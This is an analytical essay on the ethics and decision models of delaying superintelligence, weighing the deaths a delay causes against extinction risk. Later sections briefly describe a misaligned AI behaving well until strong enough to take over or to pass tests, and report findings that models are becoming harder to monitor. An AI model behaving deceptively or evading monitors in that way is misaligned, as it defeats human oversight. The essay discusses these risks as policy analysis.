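But delay loses only a tiny share of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts one billion, a year's delay costs a billionth of it, and a one-point cut in existential risk saves a hundredth of it. That makes the one-point cut worth

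1% × 1 billion years = 10 million years of delay

Galaxies will probably last longer than that, so Bostrom says "over 10 million years". He concludes that a utilitarian, who wants to produce as much well-being as possible, should simply minimise existential risk. On this calculation, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

The size of the future population doesn't affect the result, because a smaller population reduces the losses from delay and extinction in the same proportion. The result depends on how long the future lasts and how much its later years count. Bostrom says it would still hold if later benefits were discounted, but only at a very small rate. At a discount rate of 1% a year, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point justifies only about one year of delay.

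Bostrom's 2003 paper already contains the opposing argument. He wrote that if nobody then alive would live to see space settled, existing people would lose about 40 years each in an extinction, a disaster on a similar scale to world poverty, hunger and disease. But he thought they had at least a 1% chance of living to see a breakthrough in life extension, and then perhaps living for an immensely long time. Because they would have to survive until the breakthrough, they had a reason to want technology quickly. He concluded that someone with a person-affecting view must weigh deaths from old age against the risk of extinction, whereas a total utilitarian, who also counts everyone who might be born, should always choose safety. His 2026 paper works out the person-affecting position, so it doesn't retract what he said about total utilitarianism.

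### Do possible people have a claim to exist?

A couple who decide not to have a child do not wrong the child they would have had. On the person-affecting view, likewise, no one is wronged if the galaxy stays empty, however many people might have lived there.

A strict person-affecting view has trouble with the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. Suppose a government can launch superintelligence in two ways, equally good for everyone now alive. Under one plan, people in 200 years will be free and prosperous, while under the other they will live in servitude, with lives barely worth living. The choice affects who meets whom and when they conceive, so different people will be born under each plan. Those in servitude could not complain that the other plan would have been better for them, because under it they would never have existed. The view therefore gives no reason to prefer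 the free and prosperous future.

Defenders of the view can revise it to say that anyone who comes to exist has a claim to a good life, but nobody has a claim to be created. This rules out the servitude while still leaving the unborn out of the case against extinction. It also fits the common belief that people should not create a child who would live in constant agony but have no duty to create a happy one. The child in agony would have a complaint, whereas not creating a happy child leaves no child who could have one.

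Habryka also objects that if earlier generations had cared only about themselves, they would have had reason to gamble humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality. In Bostrom's now-or-never model, a 3% chance of living 1,400 years is enough to justify the gamble. If people in 1500 had taken that bet and lost, nobody alive today would have been born, and on a strict person-affecting view this would not count against their choice.

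The impersonal view has difficulties too. If an extra happy life always makes the world better, people seem to have a reason to keep having children even when they don't want them. Parfit also showed that adding up well-being can rank a vast population with lives barely worth living above a smaller one whose members flourish.

### When the numbers swamp everyone alive

If 10²³ people live in each century for a billion years, 10³⁰ people will live in total. Lowering extinction risk by one part in 10²¹ then saves a billion lives in expectation, which would make up for letting a billion living people die. Many people conclude that something must be wrong with a method in which the lives of everyone now alive barely affect the result.

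Bostrom anticipates that some readers won't simply add up lives. He answers that the conclusion holds as long as one significant part of what they value does add up. This shows how hard the conclusion is to avoid, but it won't reassure anyone who objects to the swamping, because one part of their ethics still overwhelms the rest.

A better reply is that the case for delaying AI doesn't need such extreme numbers. Someone could ignore all probabilities below one in a million and count only people alive today and those born in the next 620 years. A year of safety work that cut extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points would still be worthwhile to her, because she would break even at about 0.07 percentage points. Living people would make up about a tenth of everyone she counts, so their deaths would still matter to her decision.

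### Can anyone foresee the far future?

Barnett doubts that anyone can predict what a decision about AI will do over billions of years. He points out that experts disagree about the effects of housing policy over 20 or 30 years, even with plenty of data. Few people would accept a ruinous war because somebody had calculated that it would bring benefits in a billion years. He thinks decisions about AI should likewise depend mainly on effects people can foresee.

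But extinction is easier to foresee than most distant outcomes. Habryka argues that governments usually focus on the near term because the future is hard to predict, but that anyone can predict what a country will be like after everyone in it has died. The philosopher David Thorstad, a prominent critic of longtermism, accepts that long-term benefits could justify spending on an early programme to track dangerous asteroids. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and tracking it doesn't make it more likely to hit the Earth.

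With AI policy, it is less clear which actions reduce the risk. A participant in an online discussion of Thorstad's work points out that longtermists disagree about whether some kinds of AI safety research raise or lower it. Suppose someone thinks a pause has a 51% chance of lowering extinction risk by one percentage point and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.02 percentage points. That is far too little to justify a year's delay if only people alive today count, but it is 200,000 times the reduction that Bostrom's 2003 calculation requires. Swapping the two percentages would make the case against the pause equally strong. On the impersonal view, a slight difference in opinion about whether a policy helps can therefore make a huge difference to its expected value.

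### A future that may be short

Bostrom's figure of ten million years also depends on his assumption that humanity will last a long time if it survives AI. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that people who think extinction is likely should expect a much shorter future. In his simplest model, humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century, and each century of survival is equally valuable. The expected future is then worth (1 − *r*) ÷ *r* centuries. If *r* is 20%, that is only four centuries, because people who escape one disaster will probably soon face another.

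In this model, lowering the risk in the present century by one point adds 1 ÷ *r* years to the expected future:

| Continuing risk per century | Delay worth accepting for a one-point cut |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years |
| 0.00001% | 10 million years |

With a continuing risk of 20%, a year's delay would have to lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile, about a quarter of what the simplest calculation requires. The impersonal view would still favour waiting more than the person-affecting view does, but not overwhelmingly.

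The future could be much longer if humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall. Thorstad considers a policy that cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18%. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% a century, the policy is worth 16 centuries of human life. (He writes 160 in the text, but his formula and table give 16.) But the policy is worth less than half a century if the danger lasts 20 centuries.

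He doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will reduce the risk that much. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but technology causes most of the danger, and safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, equipment that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

Thorstad leaves out the possibility that matters most here, that AI itself ends the dangerous period. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues in reply that humanity faces the danger from superintelligence once, not every century, and that a benign superintelligence might neutralise the other threats. Anyone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing should probably give this some chance. Even a 1% chance that humanity then lasts a billion years would make a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk worth about 100,000 years of delay. Thorstad accepts that, on many assumptions, a small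 chance of lasting safety can restore enormous value to reducing the risk. His broader strategy is to combine several corrections, each of which lowers the estimated value by orders of magnitude.

One of those corrections concerns population. Birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer, so people may never fill the space available to them. A smaller future population would change how future people compare with those alive today, but not how delay compares with extinction, because population cancels out of that calculation.

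### How long would future generations wait?

Even someone who cares only about the distant future shouldn't delay superintelligence forever if it would remove other dangers that could end humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept a higher risk.

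Suppose other dangers carry a yearly extinction risk of δ until the launch and none afterwards. As before, *p* is the risk of launching now and λ is the rate at which safety research reduces it. Another year of waiting raises humanity's chance of survival by λ*p* and lowers it by δ(1 − *p*). The two are equal when

*p* = δ ÷ (δ + λ)

If research removes a tenth of the AI risk each year and other dangers pose a 20% risk per century, people should wait until the AI risk has fallen to about 2%. The next table compares the resulting waits with those from Bostrom's undiscounted model for people alive today.

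| Starting AI risk and yearly progress | Best wait for people alive today | For humanity's survival, if other dangers are 20% a century | If other dangers are 1% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling by a tenth | 8 months | 22 years | 51 years |
| 50%, falling by a tenth | 9.4 years | 30 years | 59 years |
| 50%, falling by a fiftieth | Launch at once | 80 years | 228 years |

Future generations therefore make a large difference even without astronomical numbers, because these waits depend only on humanity's chance of survival. A risk of 20% a century is a high estimate for dangers other than AI, so the last column may be closer to the truth. However, the formula assumes that research keeps removing the same share of the risk for decades.

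### If AI takes humanity's place

Barnett has a separate objection to using Bostrom's 2003 argument against AI. A misaligned superintelligence that killed everyone might go on to build its own civilisation and settle the galaxies, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone might leave no intelligent life on Earth. Barnett calls the deaths of the eight billion people now alive an absolute disaster. But he argues that if AI minds can have lives as good as ours, the astronomical loss in Bostrom's argument disappears, and the choice depends on whether living people gain or lose from faster AI.

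This argument works only if an AI civilisation would be almost exactly as valuable as a human one. If it were 99% as valuable, extinction would lose 1% of a billion-year future, and a one-percentage-point cut in risk would be worth 100,000 years of delay instead of ten million. Barnett answers that nobody knows which civilisation would be better, so people should suspend judgement. But someone who came to think AIs would probably do slightly better would have an equally strong reason to welcome a takeover, a conclusion few opponents of delay want to rely on.

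One reason to expect a worse future is that the AIs might have no experiences. Bostrom calls a technologically impressive civilisation without consciousness a "Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks it is a mistake to assume that only biological brains can produce minds that matter. But a person can agree that machines could be conscious and still doubt that the ones that seized power would be. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that they would not be, and expects conscious AIs to do no better than people, then cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a million years of delay.

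The AIs might also be conscious but care about the wrong things. Barnett compares a takeover to a new human generation replacing the last and bringing its own values. His critics reply that children share their parents' biology and much of their culture, while a misaligned AI might have almost any goal. Barnett expects AIs to inherit a good deal from human writings and from their training. That may be true of AIs in general, but a takeover that killed everyone would be evidence that the AI responsible had not learned to leave people alive, whatever else it had learned from them.

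Some critics also deny that the present generation has any right to hand over the future. They argue that people inherited their institutions and knowledge from earlier generations and owe something to the next few in return. Barnett regards special concern for the human species as a prejudice, similar to caring more about a nation than about the people in it. Yet someone could want human history to continue for the reasons Scheffler and Frick give, without thinking that human happiness counts for more than anyone else's. AI killing and replacing humans would also differ from children succeeding their parents, since children do not normally kill their parents to take their place.

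### Could concern for the future endanger people?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, agrees with Barnett that utilitarians may have no reason to prefer a human future. But in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), he warns that utilitarian thinking inside AI companies could lead to human extinction. Total utilitarianism gives equal weight to equal pleasures, whoever feels them. If AIs could produce more happiness than people from the same energy, the theory would favour giving AIs the resources that people need to live.

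Hendrycks points to a paper in which Bostrom and the philosopher Carl Shulman discuss a compromise that would give such AIs 99.99% of resources and people the other 0.01%. He also cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and that another 5% accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. The AI researcher David Krueger has told Canadian MPs that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity, according to testimony published on openparliament.ca.

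Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of the influential employees he discusses would endorse extinction. But he fears that if the public voted to keep people in control of AI, a utilitarian might think this sacrificed too much future happiness and release an AI capable of taking over. Such a person would risk extinction for the sake of future minds, whereas the reason to risk it in Bostrom's model is to benefit living people.

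There is little evidence that this is likely. Critch's percentages are one person's estimates. Some employees have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, but those links don't show that they would risk everyone's lives. Participants in the online discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* point out that people in the movement worry a great deal about human extinction. One participant adds that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue whatever goals it had, so a utilitarian who wanted a universe of happy AIs would still need to solve the alignment problem first. Such a utilitarian would therefore have a reason to wait, but this argument doesn't give them a reason to keep people in charge once the problem is solved.

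Another participant objects that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusions, and that slave owners would have disliked them too. Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, the theory that people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. This would protect humanity from being replaced by strangers, but it may give distant people very little weight. One commenter says a table in the Eigenism paper gives a family dog about three-quarters as much weight as all strangers from other cultures combined.

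### Unsure between the two views

A person who finds both views plausible could weight each by how likely she thinks it is to be right, then choose the option with the highest expected value. If she counts a living person's life equally on both views, the impersonal view almost always determines her choice. Suppose there would be 10³⁰ future lives and she gives the impersonal view a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right. Those lives would still count as 10¹⁸ lives, more than a hundred million times the number of people alive.

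But she could also match the two scales differently, by treating extinction as equally bad on both views. Living people's deaths during a delay would then count for very little on the impersonal view, and giving that view a 10% weight would lower the break-even figure for a year's delay only from 0.76 points to about 0.68. No observation could show which scale is correct, because the two views disagree about what there is to measure.

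She could avoid the problem by acting only on the view she finds more likely. This is simple, but she would ignore the other view completely even if she were only 51% confident in the first. Bostrom has mentioned a "moral parliament", in which each view gets delegates in proportion to its plausibility and the delegates negotiate. Another method scores each view's best option as 1 and its worst as 0, which gives the views equal stakes, and then applies the weights.

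The table shows what two of these methods imply when AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, other dangers pose a 20% risk per century, and people can wait up to 22 years.

| Weight on the impersonal view | Best wait if a living person's life counts equally on both views | Best wait if both views have equal stakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 8 months |
| 10% | 22 years | 1.9 years |
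| 50% | 22 years | 8.2 years |
| 100% | 22 years | 22 years |

Giving both views equal stakes prevents one with a small weight from dominating, but the results depend on which options are included. Allowing waits of up to 100 years would raise the best wait at equal weights from about eight years to 14, even though neither view favours waiting 100 years. The extra options are so bad for living people that the difference between eight and 14 years looks small by comparison.

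Negotiators might make more progress by looking at what each side would give up. In the same example, waiting five years instead of eight months would lower the average life expectancy of people now alive by about 2%, but it would achieve about half the improvement in humanity's chance of survival that a 22-year wait would. Most of the loss would fall on people who died during the longer wait, and they would have little reason to accept the bargain unless they cared about those who came after them.

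## What would going slower achieve?

The simplest calculation assumed that faster AI development saves lives and that slower development makes AI safer. Both assumptions depend on how medicine and safety research work in practice, and recent studies offer some evidence on each.

### Would faster AI bring faster cures?

Amodei forecast in 2024 that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of medical progress into five to ten, assuming that it might make major discoveries about ten times as often as people do. So far, AI has sped up some parts of scientists' work much more than others. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and surveyed more than 600 scientists. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week and spending most of that time on more research. But 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown,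 while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall's *Scientific American* article on the study, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that AI helps less in the laboratory.

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied how 1,819 academic scientists use ChatGPT. Over half of the average scientist's scientific messages were for reading or writing. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Google and OpenAI staff led these two studies, and both rely partly on scientists' accounts of their own work. The studies are therefore stronger evidence that scientists feel research is faster than that cures are coming sooner.

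Medicine may benefit less from AI than other fields. A computer can check a proposed proof almost instantly and at almost no cost, so an AI system can generate thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that each test in biomedicine is slow and costly and gives only part of the answer.

Where testing is the slowest step in developing treatments, a short delay to AI could lead to far fewer than 62 million deaths a year, because testers would still have a backlog to work through. Suppose laboratories and hospitals can test 100 possible treatments a year and AI proposes 130. After three years, 90 are waiting. If AI then proposed nothing new, the testers would still have almost 11 months of work, and patients would lose nothing during that time.

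But this assumes a better AI would only propose more treatments, when it might also propose better ones. If one in ten of the 100 treatments works, patients get ten new treatments a year. If half work, they get 50 from the same number of tests. A superintelligence might also design quicker tests or predict some results without running them. Amodei's forecast depends on improvements like these, and a survey about today's AI can't show whether they will happen.

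Cures developed with superintelligence would still need time for trials and manufacture. As the simplest calculation showed, this lag doesn't by itself make delay less harmful, but it gives other research longer to prevent some of the same deaths. If the cures took 15 years to reach most patients, and ordinary research would have prevented a fifth of natural deaths by then anyway, a year's delay would lead to about 50 million deaths instead of 62 million, and the break-even reduction in extinction risk would fall from 0.76 percentage points to 0.61.

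### Could narrower AI do the same?

Delay would do much less harm if people could get the new medicine without superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can get a good deal of it this way in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page that accompanies their book. Gene therapy and cancer vaccines are already promising, and AI built for narrow medical tasks could speed up their development without anyone building a system that might take over. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the usual example of such a tool.

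Barnett expects AlphaFold to do much less for people's health than general-purpose AI agents that can take over many kinds of human work. Medical progress needs factories, supply chains and clinics as well as discoveries. He argues that extra spending on medical research in 1925 would not have led to widespread MRI scanners, because the scanners also needed other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He thinks the same abilities make general agents both useful and dangerous, so removing the danger would also remove much of the benefit.

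Barnett is probably right that protein predictions alone won't cure ageing. Codreanu and colleagues also find that scientists use general models for analysis and coding alongside specialised ones for predictions in a particular field. But halting work on more powerful general models wouldn't take existing ones away from researchers. Without superintelligence, people could still use specialised tools and today's general models, which together offer much more than AlphaFold. The MRI example also gives a reason to doubt that superintelligence would bring cures quickly, since it too would need factories and clinics.

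Even the prospect of better medicine could justify a longer wait. Bostrom imagines people learning that, even without AGI, the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about as much risk of death as waiting 9.5 years does now (5 + 45 × 0.1), and safety researchers would have the full 50 years to work. He thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if AGI is still decades away.

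Yudkowsky also proposes preserving the brains of people who die during the delay, so that a later, safer superintelligence could revive them. He argues that an AI able to make people immortal could almost certainly restore a well-preserved brain. But nobody has ever revived a person this way, and hardly anyone signs up for preservation. If one in ten dying people had their brains preserved and half of those could be revived, preservation would prevent only 5% of the permanent deaths caused by delay.

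### Risks that build up and risks that people take once

Whether delay makes humanity safer depends partly on the kind of risk. A state risk lasts as long as people remain in a dangerous situation. For example, the cumulative chance of nuclear war grows every year that countries keep large arsenals. A transition risk comes from moving from one situation to another, and people take it only once. Launching superintelligence is mainly a transition risk, but a successful launch might end several state risks, for instance by protecting people against engineered diseases.

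The formula used earlier for humanity's survival comes from a model Binder published in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, people should keep waiting until the proportional rate at which safety improves falls to the background hazard. Safety is the probability that a launch succeeds, and the background hazard is the yearly risk of extinction from everything else.

The table assumes that research removes a tenth of the AI risk each year.

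| AI risk now | Chance of success now | Chance after another year | Proportional gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 82% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 95% | 95.5% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 99% | 99.1% | 0.1% |

If other dangers carry an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, people should wait until the AI risk is about 1%. If the AI risk starts at 20%, that takes almost 30 years. The gain from waiting another year shrinks as AI gets safer because less risk is left to remove, while the other dangers continue as before.

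A government that cares mainly about its own survival would stop waiting sooner. If it believed it had a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war, it should launch once the AI risk fell to about 9%. Sharing safety research can therefore bring the launch forward. If a new technique lowers the risk from 12% to 8%, the government has reason to launch at once, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%. Without the technique, the government would have reached its 9% threshold in less than three years and launched anyway, so the technique does harm only if someone would have used that time to persuade the government to wait longer, or forced it to.

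The launch formula for people alive today gives much shorter waits, because their own chance of dying is far higher than 0.1% a year.

### When faster growth is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. In their basic model, each level of technology has its own yearly risk of catastrophe. The total risk depends on how long humanity spends at each level, so passing quickly through the dangerous ones lowers it. If a period with a 1% yearly risk lasts 50 years, the chance of catastrophe is about 39%. If humanity moves twice as fast and gets through it in 25 years, the chance is about 22%.

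In this model, stopping technological progress is the worst choice, because any constant risk, however small, eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again and would be unlikely to survive many repetitions.

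Speed helps only if later technology is safer, and the model alone gives no reason to expect that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add an argument like Jones's, that people give up more consumption for safety as they get richer. The yearly risk may rise while people are fairly poor and then fall as they can afford more protection. Faster growth brings that safer period sooner. Expecting a richer future also gives people a reason to be more careful now, because they have more to lose.

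The argument is much weaker for AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves find that speed has an ambiguous effect on transition risks. If launching superintelligence carries a 20% risk whenever it happens, faster progress only brings that risk forward. But if safety research reduces the risk over time, faster progress means launching at a higher risk. Suppose launching today would carry a 50% risk of extinction, research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, and other dangers add 0.1% a year. The total risk is then about 20% with a launch in 20 years and about 31% with a launch in ten, because the earlier launch avoids one percentage point of other risks but involves a much less safe system.

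Their main result also requires everything that affects the risk to speed up equally, including safety measures. In one of their examples, safety measures improve at a fixed pace while the rest of technology can speed up. If the danger from technology grows with the square root of time, humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving indefinitely. If the danger grows with time raised to the power of 1.5, that chance drops to zero. AI companies can make their models more capable sooner by hiring more engineers and buying more chips, but this does not make legislatures write laws faster.

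Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster progress typically raises risk only if policy fails very badly or speed itself creates danger. This is a good general reason to doubt that slower growth is safer, but it provides little reassurance about AI, because people who want to slow AI down usually worry about those two exceptions.

### Does technology become safe through use?

Barnett would support a one-year delay if it lowered extinction risk by ten percentage points. He would not support a ten-year delay that lowered the risk by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people would die in that time. At today's death rate, the number would be about 620 million. The simplest calculation still supports both judgements, since ten years of natural deaths are equivalent to about 7.6 points of extinction risk.

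He favours speed because he thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly change the risk. In his view, aircraft, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found out what went wrong and fixed it in later versions. Stopping development would interrupt this process. He thinks AI is improving in the same way, because models have become better at doing what users want and keeping to their safety guidelines. He sees no evidence that this good behaviour is an act.

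This account fits many of AI's ordinary faults. Millions of people use each new model, so developers soon learn about wrong answers and bad advice and can correct them. Aviation improved in the same way, as investigators examined the wreckage after crashes and engineers changed the designs. But if the first serious failure of a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to investigate it or build a safer version.

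Barnett could reply that weaker systems will fail first, so people can learn what to fix. They may, but a misaligned AI too weak to seize control might behave well until it was stronger, just as it could behave well to pass tests. Barnett is right that claims of a hidden motive need evidence, but good behaviour from a system too weak to act on such a motive is poor evidence that it has none.

He also says he knows of no case in history where a general policy of caution towards very important changes clearly proved right, and he doubts that Britain should have slowed the Industrial Revolution. Caution has sometimes proved right in smaller decisions. For example, US regulators delayed approving thalidomide in the early 1960s, which spared the country most of the birth defects that the drug caused in Europe. History is bound to look encouraging about extinction, because people can look back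 only on the risks that humanity survived.

Some opponents of a pause argue that safety research itself needs more powerful models. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* made this argument, which critics called suspect in the discussion that followed. If the argument is right, a pause would do more good by starting late, which Bostrom also recommends.

### Is safety work keeping up?

Evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before their release, is mixed. In December 2025, the government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported a large improvement in safeguards against misuse. The institute's testers needed only minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of an earlier generation of models, but several hours, roughly 40 times as long, with a later one. However, every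 system they tested still had some weakness.

A year later, the institute's researchers reported that models were becoming harder to oversee. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) examined how easily a monitor can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable, and found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. One reason, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), is that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. The researchers also say that alignment is not solved, and that recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing, show that AI agents do not always behave as their developers intend.

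These results measure different things. Better safeguards make it harder for a user to get dangerous help from a model, while good monitoring helps people notice when the model itself is doing something dangerous. Monitoring matters more for the risk of a misaligned AI taking over. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) raises the possibility that models are becoming safer and harder to monitor at the same time. That could lower the risk but make it harder to confirm that the risk is low.

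The loss of monitorability is a reason to go slower even if safety research makes little progress, because the problem gets worse as developers build more capable models. A pause would at least give researchers time to replace the methods that are failing. But the loss of monitorability doesn't show how much extinction risk a year's pause would remove, and Bostrom's and Binder's formulas both depend on that number. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) argue that people urgently need better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI. Until those tools exist, an assumed improvement of 10% a year and the claim that delay would achieve nothing are both guesses.

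### Would a pause ever end?

All the benefits of waiting depend on someone eventually launching a safer system. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban, say it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They call "now or never" a false dichotomy, because people can wait until they are able to do the job properly. They also think a rushed superintelligence would kill the sick and elderly people it was supposed to save. If the risk of launching now is 95%, the corrected version of the simplest calculation supports a year's delay even if it lowers the risk by only 0.04 percentage points, because few of the people who die during that year would have survived an immediate launch.

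Some opponents of a pause fear that it would never end. Bostrom describes two ways this could happen even if nobody intended it. People could keep postponing the launch, deciding each time that today is too soon, like a swimmer who stands at the edge of cold water and keeps putting off getting in. Or the decision might always rest with people who are fairly young and healthy, for whom waiting is best. By the time they grew old, a new group of healthy people would be in charge.

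Bostrom's own model can show how much this fear should matter. In his example of a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait raised people's average remaining life from 700 years to about 910. If the wait turns into a permanent ban, they get only 40. Waiting is still better as long as the chance of a permanent ban is below about 24%:

(910 − 700) ÷ (910 − 40) ≈ 24%

With a starting risk of 20%, however, the best wait is eight months, which adds less than one year to life expectancy. A chance of about one in a thousand that the pause became permanent would be enough to make launching at once better. On these assumptions, the risk of a permanent pause is a strong argument against a delay that would make AI only slightly safer, but a much weaker one when the danger is high and research can reduce it.

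Permanent bans also seem hard to keep. One participant in the discussion of *Misaligned incentives in pause scenarios* expects people to want development to resume once they have good reason to trust AI. A commenter replying to Elmore in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* argues that market forces against a pause are already large and may grow until most of the world's investment capital goes into AI. A ban also gets harder to enforce as chips and algorithms improve. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide powers over timing.

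A ban strict enough to stop everyone for decades would give researchers time to finish their work, but it would also be the most likely to become permanent. A weak ban would probably end, but it might end before they had finished.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. Several involve bad timing. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause later, when it would help more. If campaigners demanded a pause but governments ignored them and no disaster followed, people might stop listening to warnings about AI.

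A pause could also move the work instead of stopping it. Developers might continue in secret or in less cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security could shift AI development from civilian companies to the armed forces, which might face less public scrutiny and have more interest in destructive uses. Countries might accuse one another of cheating. Preventing this could require a powerful system of surveillance and control, which might itself become oppressive.

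Progress in chips and algorithms could make the end of a pause dangerous. If the computing power available for AI doubled every year during a four-year pause, developers could use 16 times as much when it ended. They might then jump to far more capable systems without learning from the ones in between. During the pause, people would also remain exposed to dangers that more advanced AI might have reduced, including those from existing AI.

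Other items on the list are political. Calls for a pause might provoke AI companies into playing down the risks and pushing safety researchers aside, or lead some campaigners to violence. A pause might cause a recession and make people more hostile to one another. Badly written rules could slow useful products while doing nothing about the serious risks.

Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these harms are, and no single pause could cause them all. For example, a pause that companies easily evade is unlikely to create a worldwide system of control. Some of the harms would come from campaigning for a pause and could occur even if no pause followed. Bostrom accepts that a failed campaign might also do some good, such as by persuading governments to spend more on safety research.

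The danger depends heavily on who pauses and how. Bostrom compares three arrangements:

| Who pauses | How it would end | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer, using up its lead | A competitor catches up | The lead may be only a few months |
| Companies under one government's moratorium | The government lifts it | Work may move abroad or into the military |
| All countries under an international ban | The countries agree to lift it | It may last forever or need oppressive enforcement |

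He finds the leading developer's pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself, though it would have to be short if rivals didn't pause too. Countries could also agree on something more limited than a ban. If the United States and China were about to build dangerous systems at the same time, they could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

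A government could also allow companies to launch AGI as soon as it met specified safety standards. Bostrom thinks this might be better than a ban in theory, because the length of the delay would depend on how safe the system was. But he warns that it could be hard in practice to write the standards precisely enough.

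## Who may impose such a risk on everyone?

Critics of AI companies have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, while Bostrom compares it to risky surgery. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares it to a family's taxi ride. The bridge ahead starts to open for a ship, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

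| | Russian roulette | Risky surgery | Jumping the bridge | Launching superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | The player | The patient | The driver, who asks his passengers | A company or government |
| Who is at risk? | The player | The patient | Everyone in the car | Everyone alive |
| Who benefits? | Nobody | The patient | Everyone in the car, slightly | Everyone who gets the new medicine |
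| What happens otherwise? | The player stays safe | The patient dies within months | The family arrives five minutes late | People go on dying naturally, and may launch later at a lower risk |

As in the surgery comparison, people will go on dying if nobody acts, but in a closer version the surgeon would operate on everyone in town at once, healthy or sick, without asking them.

The taxi example is a closer match on who is at risk, but the driver's offer is bad whoever decides. A passenger with 40 years left would give up almost five months of life on average (1% of 40 years) to gain five minutes. Häggström, writing about OpenAI's upcoming release of GPT-5, thinks AI companies have even more reason for restraint than the driver, because nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, far more is at stake, and the companies don't ask permission. The size of the stakes is a weaker reason than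 he suggests, because superintelligence would raise the possible benefit as well as the possible loss. Gaining centuries of life is a much better reason to take a 1% risk than gaining five minutes.

Suppose instead that one of the four people in the taxi is having a heart attack, and that waiting for the bridge would raise his chance of dying by ten percentage points. Jumping now would cause 0.04 deaths on average, compared with 0.1 from waiting, and many passengers would agree to jump. But if one of them refused, the driver could at least let her out first, whereas nobody can escape a misaligned superintelligence.

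Häggström finds one precedent for risking everyone's life. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely and went ahead. He quotes a report in which three of them called further work on the question "highly desirable", though the report is dated 1946, after the test. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it similarly said that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that the risk needed more research. The people who made these decisions didn't ask the rest of the world.

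### Killing and letting die

Many people think killing someone is worse than letting someone die. As *Killing and letting die* (2001) points out, people who give nothing to famine relief may feel somewhat guilty, but they don't consider themselves murderers. If this distinction holds, it seems to favour delay. Developers whose AI killed everyone would have caused those deaths, while developers who waited would only have failed to prevent deaths from ageing and disease.

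Developers couldn't excuse themselves by saying that the AI would do the killing. Somebody who releases a tiger into a crowded park can't blame the tiger, because the people there were in no danger until he opened the cage. Even if the AI were responsible for its own choices, its developers would be more like someone who arms a murderer than a bystander.

If causing a death is ten times as bad as failing to prevent one, the break-even figure for a year's delay falls from 0.76 percentage points to about 0.08. But this distinction can't rule out every risk of killing, because then nobody could drive a car. Drivers endanger pedestrians under traffic laws that voters can change, and insurers can compensate the people they injure, whereas an extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

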